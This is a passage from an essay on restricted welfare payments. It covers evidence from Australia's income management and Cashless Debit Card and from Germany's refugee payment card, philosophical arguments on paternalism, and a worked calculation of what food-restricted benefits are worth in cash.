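| Cashless Debit Card, first three regions, from 2016 | Most people of working age on benefits | 80% | Buy alcohol, gambling or gift cards, or become cash |
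| Cashless Debit Card, Bundaberg and Hervey Bay | People under 36 on certain benefits | 80% | The same |
| German payment card, from 2024 | Asylum seekers, where the local authority uses it | All but €50 a month in most states | Become cash, go abroad or, in some states, pay online |

### Income management in the Northern Territory

Australia began income management in 2007, after an inquiry into alleged sexual abuse of Aboriginal children. Officials set aside at least half of recipients' benefits for essentials such as food and housing. Recipients could spend this money with a BasicsCard at approved shops. The government hoped parents would buy more food and less alcohol and tobacco.

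*Impact of income management on store sales in the Northern Territory* reports no beneficial effect on sales of tobacco, soft drinks, or fruit and vegetables. Soft drink sales fell when income management began and then rose again. Sales of all the products studied rose during the three months of government stimulus payments, so extra money changed shopping more than the restriction did. The policy left up to half of people's benefits unrestricted, so many smokers probably still had enough cash for cigarettes and were not, in Southworth's terms, bound by the restriction.

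Doyle, Schurer and Silburn (2020), in *Unintended Consequences of Welfare Reform*, studied how income management affected newborn babies. The government introduced it in stages between September 2007 and October 2008, so the researchers could compare pregnant women in communities that already had it with those in communities still waiting. They estimated that exposure in the womb reduced average birth weight by 95 grams and raised the chance of a low birth weight by three percentage points. They published a revised version of the paper in the *Journal of Health Economics* in 2022.

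Comparing communities in this way is much better than comparing one community before and after, because a bad year across the whole Territory would have affected both groups. The comparison does not explain why the babies were smaller. The Australian broadcaster SBS reported that pregnant women drank and smoked as much as before. Silburn told SBS that researchers still had to find out whether the harm came from the policy itself, administrative problems or the bad feeling around the policy. The answer matters for other schemes. If some women went short of food because officials were slow to set up their accounts, for example, a better launch would have prevented the harm without lifting the restriction.

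School attendance did not improve either. A related study estimated that it fell by 2.7 percentage points on average in the short run, according to the Life Course Centre, an Australian research centre.

### How the Cashless Debit Card worked

The Cashless Debit Card began in March 2016 in Ceduna, a remote district of South Australia, and a month later in East Kimberley, in Western Australia. The government later added the Goldfields, also in Western Australia, and the Queensland towns of Bundaberg and Hervey Bay. In Ceduna and East Kimberley, most people who had to use the card were Indigenous.

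The government paid 20% of a person's benefit into an ordinary bank account and the other 80% onto the card. One-off payments, such as the grant for a new baby, went onto the card in full. Unlike the BasicsCard, the card worked at most shops with a card reader. People could also use it to buy cigarettes.

The Cashless Debit Card did not work at businesses that mainly sold alcohol or gambling. Supermarkets that also sold alcohol needed a way to block individual items. When a cashier scanned a bottle of wine, the till sent a warning to the payment terminal. If the customer then tried to pay with the card, the terminal cancelled the payment and displayed "Cancelled, Restricted Item". The customer could put the bottle back or pay for it another way. Large chains introduced this system in 2018, but by September 2021 only 30 small and medium-sized shops had it.

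People stayed on the card if they moved to another part of Australia. They could apply to leave by showing that they managed their money responsibly, or get an exemption if the card seriously endangered their health. The Australian National Audit Office's *Implementation and Performance of the Cashless Debit Card Trial* (2022) reports that 16,685 people were on the card in February 2022 and only 591 had ever left through these routes. A community worker in the Goldfields told evaluators that she had helped ten people apply and all ten were still waiting. The scheme cost A$36.5 million in the 2020–21 financial year, or about A$2,200 for each person on the card in early 2022.

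### Evidence on drinking and gambling

Supporters of the card rely mainly on the Department of Social Services' *Cashless Debit Card Trial Evaluation* (2017). For the evaluation, the research firm ORIMA interviewed 552 people on the card in Ceduna and East Kimberley in August and September 2016, and 479 in May and June 2017. In the second round, 41% of those who drank before the trial said they now drank less often, up from 25% in the first. Among people who had gambled, 48% said they did so less often, up from 32%. Of the participants, 45% said they could save more than before, and 40% of those looking after children said they could care for them better.

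Some of the evidence did not depend on interviews. Poker machines in and around Ceduna took 12% less money in the trial's first year than in the year before. Alcohol-related hospital visits fell in Ceduna, and community patrols in two East Kimberley towns picked up fewer drunk people. But crime figures did not improve, apart from those for drug-driving and public drunkenness in Ceduna.

ORIMA tried to rule out other explanations. Both regions already limited alcohol sales, but the limits were old and loose (one person in East Kimberley could buy 22.5 litres of full-strength beer a day), so they probably did not cause a new fall in drinking. The trial also paid for extra drug and alcohol services. ORIMA compared people who had used such services with people who had not, and concluded that the card had an effect of its own.

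A University of Adelaide team (2021) found smaller changes in a larger 2019 survey, which also covered the Goldfields and had 1,963 valid responses. Of those who drank, 22% said they now drank less often and 25% said they drank less at a time, while 55% reported none of the reductions on the survey's list. Nearly half of all participants never drank, so about a quarter of everyone on the card had cut down in some way. The share who gambled fell from 14.4% in the year before the card to 11% while on it, mostly because people who had gambled once a month or less stopped.

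The Adelaide team concluded that drinking had clearly fallen but could not attribute the whole decline to the card. The regions had adopted other alcohol policies, and police had become more active in breaking up card games in parks. Some interviewees thought the gamblers had moved out of sight rather than stopped.

Both surveys relied on people's memories of how much they used to drink, and neither had a comparison group of similar people without the card. People often understate their drinking to strangers, though this would not create a false fall if they understated both past and present drinking. But they knew the government had introduced the card to reduce drinking, and some may have thought that reporting a fall would help them get off it. The poker machine takings are stronger evidence, although they include money from players who were not on the card.

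The Audit Office concluded that the department had not shown that the card was meeting its aims. The second evaluation arrived 18 months late and had weaknesses similar to the first. The Adelaide team told the auditors that the department's terms had specified a single survey without a control group. The department replied that bidders could have proposed a better design. A 2018 law required an independent expert to review any evaluation, but none did. The department still used the Adelaide results to report that it had met its target for reducing social harm. In December 2020 Parliament removed one of the card's legal aims, which was to find out whether less cash led to less violence.

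### Abolition and replacement

The Labor Party promised in 2021 to abolish the card and won the election the following year. Amanda Rishworth, the new social services minister, called the card "dehumanising and stigmatising". In *Abolishing the Cashless Debit Card*, she put the previous government's spending on the scheme at more than $170 million. Parliament passed the repeal in September 2022.

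Cards remained compulsory in some places. A later report by the Australian National Audit Office describes the replacement, Enhanced Income Management, which began in March 2023 and used the same card technology. People in the Northern Territory and in the Cape York and Doomadgee regions of Queensland had to move to it. People in the other regions left the old card and could volunteer for the new one. By March 2024, between 10,000 and 11,000 people were on the new scheme, about 4% of them by choice, and nearly 20,000 more were still on the BasicsCard.

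Supporters of the old card can now also point to a University of Adelaide review, which found more reports of alcohol use and gambling in the former card areas after the card was scrapped, according to HR Career's *Scrapped card users surveyed*. The review did not establish the cause, and it also considered local trends and the rising cost of living as possible explanations. If surveys are too weak to show that the card reduced drinking and gambling, they are also too weak to show that removing it increased them. Still, reports of a fall when the card arrived and a rise when it left make an effect more likely than either would alone.

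### Germany's payment card

Germany's federal and state governments agreed in November 2023 to pay asylum seekers by card. Politicians of the centre-right CDU/CSU and the liberal FDP particularly wanted to stop recipients from sending money to relatives abroad, according to tuenews INTERNATIONAL's *Payment card for refugees?*. Brücker (2024), in *Wissenschaftliche Einschätzung der Bezahlkarte für Geflüchtete*, records that the cabinet approved a change to the law on asylum seekers' benefits on 1 March 2024. Since May 2024, authorities have been able to pay these benefits by card.

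The law permits the card but does not require it, and each state sets its own rules. AWO, a welfare organisation that runs advice centres and refugee housing, opposes the card. Its *Zwei Jahre Bezahlkarte für Geflüchtete* (2026) reports that after two years every state except Berlin had introduced it. In 13 of the 16 states, each person could withdraw no more than €50 a month in cash. Four states blocked online purchases with the card, and five did not allow bank transfers even within Germany. Where transfers were allowed, an authority often had to approve the recipient in advance. Nobody could send money abroad from the card.

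Many cities refused to take part. In North Rhine-Westphalia, the most populous state, about half of the local councils voted against the card, including those of Düsseldorf and Münster. Researchers could therefore compare similar towns with and without the card to test whether it reduces remittances or discourages people from coming to Germany.

AWO's evidence covers daily life and office work. Its advisers saw no clear reduction in the authorities' workload, because staff had to answer many new questions about how the card worked. The advisers also spent time on card problems instead of their usual advice. This may accurately describe what reaches AWO's advice centres, but people whose cards work well have less reason to visit one.

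Volunteers have found a way around the cash limit. In Tübingen, in the south-west, refugees buy vouchers in shops with the card and exchange them for cash once a week at a community centre, according to tuenews INTERNATIONAL's *One year of payment cards for refugees in the Tübingen district* (2026). Supporters can spend the vouchers on their own shopping, so neither side loses money.

Supporters' grocery spending limits how far these swaps can grow. If 100 refugees each want another €100 a month in cash, they need €10,000 in total, so about 33 supporters who each spend €300 a month on groceries would have to do all their shopping with the vouchers. That is feasible in a university town with an active campaign, but much harder in a village. Swaps also depend on the law, and AWO reports that volunteers often face new rules that make some forms of help, including swaps, a criminal offence.

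### Shame at the checkout

The Adelaide survey asked people how often they felt embarrassed about being on the card, and 73% said sometimes or more often, including 58% who said most or all of the time. Three-quarters felt that others discriminated against them because of the card, and as many thought it unfair that they were on it. The answers hardly differed between men and women, between Indigenous and other participants, or between regions.

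In interviews, people explained that everybody knew the purpose of the card. Shop assistants and neighbours therefore took its holders for addicts, gamblers or neglectful parents. One woman said she neither drank, gambled nor took drugs, but felt that the card branded her. Her granddaughter refused to take it to a match with her: "No nanna, it's shame carrying the Indue card down to football." (Indue was the company that issued it.)

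Two years earlier, ORIMA had reported that only 4% of its respondents mentioned stigma or shame. Those respondents raised the subject themselves, while the Adelaide survey asked everyone about it directly. People seldom volunteer that they are ashamed, so 4% is surely too low. The Adelaide figure of 73% may be too high, because fewer than half of the people contacted replied, and the angriest may have been the most willing to do so. Some may also have used the question to protest against the policy. Even so, the non-respondents would have to be very different from the respondents for the true figure to be a small minority.

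Schurer's slides for the University of Sydney (2018) cite a 2008 review of income management in the Northern Territory, in which people had already described embarrassment, stigma and frustration at losing control.

Allcott and colleagues found that American recipients also reported stigma from the 2026 SNAP bans. Recipients' distinctive payment card already exposed them, but the bans created more occasions when a cashier turns down an item in front of other customers, and the inconsistent lists make refusals hard to predict. In Germany, an adviser told AWO that many people discover only at the till that their card does not work there, and must then explain themselves to the whole queue.

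### Refused payments and cheaper goods

About 37% of people in the Adelaide survey reported problems using the card. The share was 21% in East Kimberley and more than 40% in the other two regions. In the survey's open comments, the most common complaint was too little cash. Among those who mentioned any problem, 23% said they could not pay at places that take only cash, and 15% said they could not buy cheap or second-hand goods online. One interviewee said a sofa on Facebook could cost a tenth of the shop price.

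The block on alcohol sometimes stopped people from buying other things. In remote areas the only petrol station may also be the restaurant and the motel, and it usually has a licence to sell alcohol. A traveller whose card failed there could not buy fuel, a meal or a bed for the night.

A limit on cash can constrain a non-drinker more than a drinker. Suppose two women each receive A$600 a fortnight, with A$480 on the card and A$120 in cash. One spends A$100 in cash on beer and buys everything else at the supermarket, so the card changes nothing for her. The other never drinks, but wants to buy a second-hand washing machine for A$100 and give her children A$40 for school and sports. She is A$20 short of cash, although she has hundreds of dollars on the card. She can buy a new machine with the card at a higher price, or wait.

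Refugees in Germany face the same problem with a tighter limit. AWO describes a family that used to buy fruit and vegetables at a weekly market and had to switch to a more expensive supermarket. Second-hand shops, hairdressers and small repair businesses often don't take the card. Parents have trouble paying for school trips and sports clubs, and many law firms have no card reader, so it is harder for asylum seekers to pay for help with their cases. Their benefits are already lower than Germany's ordinary basic support, so higher prices cut into a very small income.

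Self-reports are good evidence on these points, because people know whether a shop refused their card or a sofa was cheaper second-hand, whatever they think of the government. Estimates of how common the problems are depend on whom researchers ask. The Adelaide team drew its sample from everyone on the card. In Hamburg, campaigners interviewed users between October 2025 and January 2026 through a complaints office, and *Erfahrungen im Umgang mit der Bezahlkarte in Hamburg* (2026) concludes that the card intrudes deeply on everyday life. Accounts from people who contact a complaints office can show which problems occur, but not how common they are.

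### Control over money

About half of the Indigenous participants in the Adelaide survey said they felt more in control of their lives at least sometimes since getting the card, compared with 30% of non-Indigenous participants in the Goldfields. Interviewees said the card had helped some women keep money from a partner who drank, and some older people refuse relatives who pressed them for cash, because it gave them a reason to say no. But it exposed some older people to theft, because they needed a relative's help to use it and gave away their PIN.

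The survey question was how often participants felt *more* in control. The evaluators treated answers of "never" and "hardly ever" as a loss of control, which would mean that slightly more than half of all participants had lost some. The wording doesn't support this, because someone whose life had not changed would also answer "never". The survey is better evidence that a large minority gained control than that a majority lost it.

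Questions about particular money problems, such as running short before payday, are more informative. In about three-quarters of the answers, people reported no change since the card began. About two-thirds of the reported changes were for the worse. The gains went mainly to people who had been in the worst financial trouble or had been harmed by other people's drinking and gambling. People who had managed well before were more likely to report that the card had created a problem.

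Interviewees told alarming stories both for and against the card. One worker in East Kimberley reported attending a violent death about every two months before the card and none in the roughly two years since. Another described a woman who said she had tried to kill herself three times because her children harassed her over the card. The evaluators did not verify either account, and neither can show how the card affected the number of suicides.

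### Volunteers and people with no choice

Wage earners and pensioners in the trial areas could volunteer for the Australian card, but as of May 2017 only six people out of more than 2,100 had done so. That was too few for either evaluation to compare volunteers' experience with that of people the government had compelled to use the card.

In the Adelaide survey, 74% wanted to come off the card, while 11% to 20%, depending on the region, wanted to stay on it. A small majority of those who wanted to stay would have preferred to have less of their money restricted. People on parenting benefits, older people and those who had been in serious hardship were more likely to want to stay, and hardly anyone under 30 did.

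Far fewer people acted on that preference when abolition gave them a choice. Of the 16,616 people on the card in September 2022, 3,858 had moved to the new scheme by law by the following March. Of the other 12,800 or so, who were free to leave, 181 (1.4%) volunteered to stay on a card. People had to act to stay on a card and could leave by doing nothing, so inertia may explain why many didn't volunteer. Inertia would also have kept many people on the card if the government had enrolled everyone and let them leave on request.

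Most people who wanted the card to continue were not on it. In the Adelaide interviews, local officials, service staff and community leaders generally wanted to keep it in some form, while most of those who wanted it to end were participants. The officials and leaders could see changes in the streets that one household might miss, such as fewer drunk people or more families in the parks. But they did not have to live with the card's restrictions.

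## Arguments about paternalism and autonomy

Better surveys could settle how the Australian card affected drinking, but whether officials should decide how their neighbours spend money depends on when paternalism, or limiting people's choices for their own good, is justified.

A restriction can harm someone in three ways. It can narrow her choices. It can lower her standing, because other people treat her as someone who can't manage money. It can also make her more dependent on whoever writes the rules.

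The household with $1,000 in wages and $300 in food vouchers buys $390 of food whether it gets vouchers or cash, so the vouchers take away nothing it wants. Its members may still feel ashamed when a cashier turns down an item, and a new minister could take another item off the approved list next month. Southworth's analysis covers only the range of choices, so a voucher that is as good as cash in his sense can still do harm.

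### Cash and the recipient's own judgement

The American economist Milton Friedman thought cash was the most useful form of help because the recipient can decide what she needs. In *Capitalism and Freedom* (1962) he proposed a negative income tax, a cash payment that Tobin also supported. He hoped it would replace the many separate programs for farmers, tenants and the old.

According to *The Anti-Paternalistic Case for Basic Income*, the libertarian philosopher Matt Zwolinski also objects that governments often give goods rather than money because officials doubt that poor people would spend it wisely. The essay treats his argument as one of the few explicit defences of the anti-paternalist case, and finds several different moral considerations in it.

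Zwolinski makes two separate arguments. The first is that recipients are better off with cash, which researchers can test. Randomised trials give that claim fair support, with exceptions such as Niger, where food parcels did more than cash. He also objects to distrusting recipients, and that objection would stand even if a particular official knew better than a particular recipient.

Friedman himself supported one kind of restricted money. He proposed that governments give parents vouchers for approved schooling, partly because everyone gains when children get a basic education. He trusted parents to choose the school but did not let them spend the money on anything else. His argument for cash is therefore about adults buying things for themselves.

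### Freedom to do whatever one might want

The Belgian philosopher Philippe Van Parijs argued in *Real Freedom for All* (1995) that freedom requires means as well as rights. In his view, a person is freer the more she can do whatever she might want to do, so a just society pays everyone the highest unconditional income it can sustain. Van Parijs (2016), in *Basic Income*, defines such an income as cash with no limits on what people buy or when they buy it. This excludes food stamps, housing grants, and money that people may spend but not save, which the French writer Jacques Duboin had proposed. Van Parijs and Vanderborght write that their plea for a basic income is "emphatically not based" on the idea that the robots are coming.

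Van Parijs, unlike Southworth, counts the loss of options that people might want, not just those they do want. When vouchers cap the household's spending on rent and clothes at $1,000, Southworth counts no loss because the household wants to spend only $910 on them. Van Parijs would count one, because the household might have wanted a bigger flat and could not have had it. On his view, nearly every restriction takes away some freedom, whether or not it changes what anybody buys.

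That loss is hard to measure. *Why We Demand an Unconditional Basic Income* (2024) objects that real freedom is so broad, and so hard to measure, that it is unclear what policy it supports. A free nursery place, for example, takes away a parent's chance to spend the same money on a car, but it may allow her to take a job, and there is no agreed way to compare the two.

Real freedom gives a strong presumption in favour of cash, and exceptions need further arguments. Van Parijs makes some exceptions himself. In il manifesto's interview *Philippe Van Parijs*, he calls free schooling and universal health insurance a sort of basic income in kind, and says he would not replace them with cash. He admits that it can be hard to choose between a higher income and better nursery schools. He also thinks it wise to protect a basic income from creditors, although that makes it harder for people to pledge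 the money as they like.

### Dependence on whoever writes the list

The Irish philosopher Philip Pettit defines freedom as non-domination, and he counts a person as free only if nobody can interfere in her life at will. On this view, a slave whose kind master lets him do as he pleases is still unfree, because the master could stop him at any moment.

When Indiana banned soda purchases with SNAP, a recipient who drinks only water lost no choice she cared about. But she learned that officials can remove items from the list of allowed purchases, and that they could next remove something she buys. An authority that pays ordinary cash has no such list. Individual offices also hold some of this power. German authorities often had to approve each person to whom a card holder wanted to transfer money, which is close to what Pettit means by interference at will.

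Some writers in Pettit's tradition support a universal basic income because they worry about such bureaucracies, according to *Would a Universal Basic Income Advance Republican Liberty?* (2025). The article itself is about employers, and how far a basic income would lower the cost of losing or leaving a job. Restricted money would lower that cost less, because a worker who quits over a bad boss needs money for rent and bus fares as well as groceries.

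Unrestricted cash does not make anyone independent of the payer, however. A legislature that cannot choose a recipient's groceries can still halve her income, which frightens people more. Pettit accepts power over people if they can control it through elections, courts and appeals. SNAP recipients used that kind of control in June 2026, when they sued and a judge cancelled the approvals for five states' bans. By Pettit's standard, a public list that recipients can challenge is much better than a caseworker's discretion or the kind of company terms of service that Weeks feared in Altman's plan.

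### Asking for a limit

Some people defend restrictions without assuming that poor people are foolish. They point out that people of every income look for help in keeping their resolutions. *Economics and the Social Meaning of Money* (Morduch 2015) describes an experiment in which a Philippine bank offered customers an extra savings account that locked their money until they reached a date or an amount they had set themselves. Women who got the offer saved far more, while men's savings did not measurably change.

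People can also prefer goods to cash for reasons other than self-control. *Beneficiary Views on Cash and In-Kind Payments* (2020) reports that most recipients in Ethiopia's large safety net, which pays mostly in cash, said they would prefer at least part of their payment in food. No more than 17% wanted only cash in any year. The preference for food grew when food prices rose, so recipients seem mainly to have wanted protection from inflation.

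The natural reply is that people who want a limit can choose one. The bank's customers volunteered and picked their own goals, whereas the Australian government restricted 80% of almost everybody's benefit. Six wage earners and pensioners volunteered for that card when they were allowed to.

Defenders can answer that weak will also stops people from signing up, so those who most need a limit won't volunteer for one. That is plausible, and it supports putting people on a card by default and letting them leave by text message. It does not support the Australian exit rules, which let hardly anyone off the card.

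### Envelopes and tin cans

Families often restrict what their own money can be spent on. *The Social Meaning of Money* (Zelizer, 1994) collects examples, most of them from the United States between 1870 and 1930. Working-class housewives kept money for the mortgage, utilities and entertainment in separate tin cans or labelled envelopes. In families of unemployed men in the 1930s, the rent from a spare room might go to the mortgage and a child's earnings to school clothes, each kept in its own china pitcher.

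People still earmark money for particular uses. Morduch's research teams tracked the finances of 235 low- and middle-income American households for a year. One couple in San Jose, whom he calls Dolores and Antonio, put Antonio's regular pay towards the bills and most of Dolores's into an emergency fund. They kept what he earned on the side by fixing motorcycles for "fun stuff". They had lost a house in the housing crash and budgeted strictly, and the fun money let them enjoy something without guilt. If their car had broken down, nobody would have stopped them from spending that money on repairs.

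An earmark differs from a restriction in that people can override it. Soman and Cheema tested earmarks among labourers in rural India, whose savings went into sealed envelopes that they could open whenever they wanted. Splitting the money between two envelopes raised savings, and so did putting a photograph of the labourer's children on the envelope. A government that wants families to spend money on children could likewise label it for that purpose and still let them spend it on anything.

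Labels are too weak to protect money in some homes. Some women on the Australian card valued it because it kept money from a partner who drank, which a label would not have done. The giver and the receiver may also disagree about what a label means. When another woman in Morduch's study, whom he calls Susan, was in prison, her husband sent her $50 gifts to buy supplies at the prison store. She gave part of the money to prisoners who had nobody to send them any. He objected because he had meant it for her, but giving made her feel less like a passive recipient.

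When outsiders earmark money, they also pass judgement on the people who receive it. In *Twenty Years After The Social Meaning of Money*, a reply to Zelizer, the sociologist Marion Fourcade argues that special kinds of money rank people and can honour or humiliate them. A welfare card implies that its holder needs watching, while a wedding cheque does not, though it too is given for a purpose.

Cash can also feel demeaning. Kassirer, Jami and Kouchaki, in *Is In-kind Kinder than Cash?*, studied food-insecure people in a field experiment in Kenya and four online experiments in the United States, with 3,110 participants in all. People offered money by a charity felt worse about it than people offered food, and were less willing to take it. Money made the offer feel more like a market transaction. The difference did not appear when the aid came from a government, which is the case that matters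 most for a national income, so the result gives no reason to think that citizens would find food kinder than money.

### Children and taxpayers

Friedman's exception for schooling suggests that the case for limits is strongest when parents are spending on behalf of their children. A child does not choose what her parents buy, so respecting their choices is not the same as respecting hers.

Yet governments can help children without telling parents what to buy. Morduch cites a study of Brazilian cities by Duncan Thomas, who found that a mother's income had twenty times as large an effect on her children's survival as the same income earned by a father. Families where mothers have their own income differ in other ways, so the true figure may be smaller. But the finding influenced Mexico's decision to pay its cash benefits to mothers, and other governments have copied this.

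Many voters feel that taxpayers should be able to set terms on the support they fund, just as a donor may give a coat instead of the money to buy one. Zwolinski replies that the state should not make support depend on recipients living as it sees fit. A tax-financed benefit also differs from a gift because the recipient has a legal right to it and has often paid taxes, or will later.

Taxpayers' claim to control how recipients spend the money is weakest where it comes from common property. Alaska pays its residents a dividend from a fund it built with oil royalties, and they receive it as owners. Senator Sanders's proposed fund would treat AI wealth the same way. If a government instead taxed AI companies and paid benefits from the budget, the companies and their shareholders could say that the money had been theirs. Even then, a rule against buying soda with the benefits would give them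 little beyond the knowledge that recipients had bought it with other money.

### Why people restrict others

Ambuehl, Bernheim and Ockenfels (2020), in *What Motivates Paternalism?*, tested the motives directly, in a paper that the *American Economic Review* published in 2021. In the summer of 2018 they brought 303 people into a laboratory in Cologne and asked them to decide which options a later participant would have. Each option combined money that day with money six months later. One menu looked like this:

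| Option | That day | Six months later | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most patient | €0 | €15 | €15 |
| Middle | €3 | €10 | €13 |
| Least patient | €5 | €1 | €6 |

The 303 people could remove any options as long as one remained, or they could leave all the options in place and send advice. They earned nothing from either choice, so self-interest could not explain a restriction.

Across four menus of this kind, participants removed the least patient option 33% of the time, the middle one 12% of the time and the most patient one 5% of the time. About 38% never removed anything in these rounds. In 65% of the cases where participants removed an option, they said the shorter menu was better for the other person, and in 26% they said it was worse. One wrote that he wanted to protect the chooser "from himself".

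Participants restricted the menus slightly more often when the researchers delayed every payment by a week, so they were not just protecting others from the pull of immediate cash, the reason economists often give for such limits. They paid some attention to the other person's wishes, allowing on average 31 cents less early money to someone who regretted being impatient than to someone impatient and content. Mostly, though, they steered others towards their own ideals, and the more patient a participant was with her own money, the more patience she imposed.

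Participants also misjudged how much their limits would constrain others, because they tended to assume, wrongly, that other people would choose much as they would. Patient participants set stricter limits than impatient ones but expected those limits to constrain people about as often. The same mistake would lead a voter who never drinks soda to think that a soda ban would affect hardly anyone. Outside the game, lighter drinkers were more willing to support higher alcohol taxes in a neighbouring country.

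The stakes were a few euros, and the design removed most motives other than well-meant paternalism. Real voters may also resent paying or dislike the recipients. The experiment shows that such paternalism is common and often mistaken, but it does not measure how much of the support for food cards comes from it.

In *Why Is So Much Redistribution In-Kind and Not in Cash?*, Liscow and Pershing (2022) asked Americans to choose between a cash transfer to poor people and one that recipients could spend only on a bundle of "necessities". Some respondents first read information or arguments. The survey ran for 12 days in April 2020. The study's registration (Liscow, 2020) lists a planned sample of 2,500, with 1,000 in a control group and the rest in three groups of 500.

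The general public overwhelmingly preferred that poor people receive necessities rather than cash, as did majorities in nearly every subgroup, mainly because they believed poor people would spend cash on the wrong things. A separate sample of what the researchers call intellectual elites did not share this preference. Explaining the value of choice won some people over to cash, but a majority still opposed it. Poor respondents preferred cash, though less strongly than the public preferred necessities. A sizeable minority of them wanted the limits, and many of these expected the limits to help with self-control, which is the argument from the Philippine savings accounts.

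Respondents also said they would give considerably more in necessities than in cash, which creates a hard choice for recipients. Under the formula from Southworth's analysis, $900 in food vouchers is worth about $785 in cash to the household with $1,000 in wages. If voters would pay only $700 in cash, the household would be materially better off with the vouchers, though this comparison leaves out its standing and independence. The survey answers were also hypothetical, so respondents gave up no money by offering more. Liscow registered the study four months after it ended, so the registration cannot show which comparisons the researchers had planned, but the main result is too lopsided for that to matter much.

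### Goods that money should not buy

The American philosopher Michael Walzer gives a reason for restriction that doesn't depend on people having poor judgement. In *Spheres of Justice* (1983) he argues that different goods should be shared in different ways. Medical care should go to the sick and public offices to the qualified, while money is a good way to share out luxuries. Injustice arises when people who have plenty of one good, usually money, can use it to get all the others. He concludes that societies should block some sales, such as those of votes and court verdicts, and provide some goods according to need.

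Tobin reached a similar conclusion by asking which goods people want everyone to have enough of. Walzer asks what a good means to the people who share it, and one objection is that they often disagree. Some citizens see a home as a basis of family life that nobody should lose, and others see it as an investment. Walzer would leave such disputes to democratic argument, which lets the majority decide.

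Walzer's theory supports free clinics and schools much better than it supports grocery cards. Few people object to selling bread. Walzer also recognised that people in a rich society need ordinary possessions to take part in it as equals, and cash lets them get these. Most importantly, his limits apply to the rich, as when a ban on selling votes stops a millionaire from buying them, while a list of approved groceries restricts only the person holding the card.

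### Limits on oneself, on everyone and on the poor

The same rule can be harmless or degrading, depending on who sets it and for whom. A saver who locks her own account narrows her choices, but she loses no standing and is not bound by restrictions someone else chose.

Voters can also collectively restrict their own choices. Americans cannot legally sign away future Social Security payments, and the voters who keep that rule expect to live under it. Some voters would rather be free to borrow against those payments, and the majority overrules them. But unlike the Cologne participants, members of the majority also bear the consequences if they have misjudged the rule's drawbacks.

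A spending restriction that applies to everyone avoids most of the stigma. Van Parijs remarks that there is nothing humiliating about benefits that go to all citizens, and in a Korean pilot county the mayor's family holds the same local currency as everybody else. But a universal restriction does less to protect poor people's choices. A resident with savings can spend the currency at the village shop and use her own money in the city, while her neighbour who lives on a small pension has no other money to use.

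Spending restrictions that apply only to poor people are the hardest to defend, because voters who will never face them choose for those who do. SNAP recipients can at least vote, though they are a minority. Most asylum seekers in Germany can neither vote on their payment card nor refuse it. One test is whether supporters of a restriction would accept it on their own pensions.

### Privacy and programmable money

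Some restrictions require the issuer to collect far more information than others. The issuer needs to know only the date to enforce an expiry date, but it needs a register of shops to limit where people spend the money. It must know who holds each balance to stop people passing money on. Limits on which goods people can buy require tills that check every item, like those in Australian supermarkets. The issuer need not keep a record of each purchase, but holders have little way of knowing whether it does.

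Unrestricted money also leaves a record, unless it is in notes and coins. The Open Encyclopedia of Anthropology's *Cash transfers* describes how cash programmes depend on digital payment systems and change relations between states and citizens. If a basic income were paid onto a bank card, the bank would know where each person shops, but it would have no reason to refuse the sale.

Programmable money goes further because the limit is part of the money itself. The European Commission's 2023 proposal for a digital euro defines programmable money as digital money with a built-in logic that keeps its units from being fully interchangeable. With a programmable payment, by contrast, the holder gives the order, for example to pay the rent on the first of the month, and can cancel it. Zelizer expected electronic money to multiply people's distinctions between kinds of money, and a budgeting app with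 a separate pot for holidays serves the same purpose as a tin can of cash set aside for them.

Central bankers have said different things about whether they would use their power to restrict how people spend digital currency. In October 2020 Agustín Carstens, then head of the Bank for International Settlements, which serves the world's central banks, said that a central bank would have absolute control over the rules for using its digital currency, and the technology to enforce them. Opponents of these currencies have quoted him ever since. That month the Chinese city of Shenzhen gave 50,000 residents 200 yuan each in the central bank's digital currency, to spend within a week at shops in one district.

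The European Commission's proposal would ban a programmable digital euro but allow payments that the user makes conditional. The European Central Bank, which would issue the currency, has repeatedly said that it would never be programmable. In the bank's public consultation, 43% of more than 8,000 respondents chose privacy as the most important feature. In 2023 the Bank of England and the British Treasury said that they would not program a digital pound, though private firms could offer such functions to users who agreed. In the United States, President Trump ordered federal agencies in January 2025 not to create a digital dollar, citing privacy as one reason.

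By Pettit's standard, a law against restricting how people spend a central bank digital currency protects them better than a central bank's promise, because the bank could change its mind. But even such a law would protect benefit recipients very little. Australia, Germany and the United States have all restricted benefits without a central bank digital currency, using cards that contractors run for the government. The European ban would apply to the digital euro, so a ministry could still load benefits onto a card that refuses certain shops or goods.

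## Whether the findings hold when people have no wages

Most people who have received restricted money also had ordinary money to spend. The payments in Ecuador and Indonesia were small supplements to what households already had. In the 2024 fiscal year, the average household on SNAP had a gross income of $1,117 a month in addition to a benefit of $341, as Ward and Monkovic (2026) report in *Characteristics of Supplemental Nutrition Assistance Program Households*. A third of SNAP households received Social Security, and 28% had earnings.

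Restrictions often do recipients little harm because recipients also have other money to spend. This is why the household with $1,000 in wages lost nothing from the restriction on its $300 in food vouchers.

About 19% of SNAP households, or some 4 million, have no income that the program counts. SNAP benefits can't be spent on rent, so these households must also rely on relatives, odd jobs, savings or another program. In a country where most people had lost their wages, relatives and odd jobs would help less.

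### The same $1,300 without wages

Suppose the household loses its $1,000 in wages and the government raises its support to $1,300 a month, of which $800 can be spent only on food and $500 is cash. If all $1,300 were cash, the household would spend $390 on food and $910 on other things. Because only $500 is cash, it can spend at most $500 on other things, so it buys $800 of food.

To put a price on the loss, we need a measure of the household's satisfaction. A household that spends 30% of any unrestricted budget on food has preferences that fit the formula

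food^0.3 × other^0.7

With $800 of food and $500 of other things, the formula gives about 576. If the household had *M* dollars in cash to divide as it liked, the formula would give 0.543 × *M*, which equals 576 when *M* is about $1,060. The restriction therefore costs the household about $240 a month, or 18% of its income, although the government pays out the full $1,300.

The last dollar of food is worth only about 27 cents to this household, so it will sell vouchers if someone offers 60 cents on the dollar. Each sale leaves it with less food and more cash, so it values the next dollar of food more. It stops when a dollar of food is worth 60 cents to it, after selling $310 of vouchers for $186. It then has $490 of food and $686 of other things, which is as good as about $1,140 in cash. Resale recovers about $80 of the $240 loss, and the buyers get $310 of food for $186.

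The result depends heavily on how much of the $1,300 the government locks.

| Locked for food | Cash | Worth in cash, no resale | Vouchers sold at 60 cents | Worth in cash, with resale |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $300 | $1,000 | $1,300 | $0 | $1,300 |
| $500 | $800 | $1,280 | $0 | $1,280 |
| $650 | $650 | $1,200 | $130 | $1,210 |
| $800 | $500 | $1,060 | $310 | $1,140 |
| $1,000 | $300 | $790 | $550 | $1,050 |
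| $1,300 | $0 | Nothing | $910 | $910 |

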